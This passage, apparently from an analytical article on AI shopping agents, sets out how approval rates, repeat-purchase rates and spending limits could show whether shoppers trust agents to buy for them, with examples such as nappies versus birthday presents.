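| Purchases of the same basket at the same price, with shoppers randomly assigned to an agent or the shop's checkout | About equal once the agent works well | Higher at the shop's checkout |
| Use of spending limits set in advance, once available | Spreads to many kinds of goods | Stays with routine goods such as washing powder |

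Suppose agents prepare correct orders for 1,000 users, and 300 approve them. If 600 of the other 700 then buy the same goods directly from the shop, they wanted the products but not the agent's checkout. If most of the 700 buy nothing, they were probably just browsing, and the low approval rate is weak evidence about whether people will let agents buy for them.

The repeat-purchase rate is probably the easiest of these figures to publish. Tedeschi has said that customers seem to return but has not given a rate, and Stripe could calculate one from the payments it already processes. Even a high early rate might not be typical of shoppers in general, because people who try an agent within weeks of its launch are likely to be unusually keen on the technology.

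Each explanation could hold for different purchases. A parent may want to see the options for a birthday present but might happily let an agent reorder nappies every month. Instant Checkout sold supplements more easily than televisions, which is consistent with this, but its one-item basket could also explain the difference.
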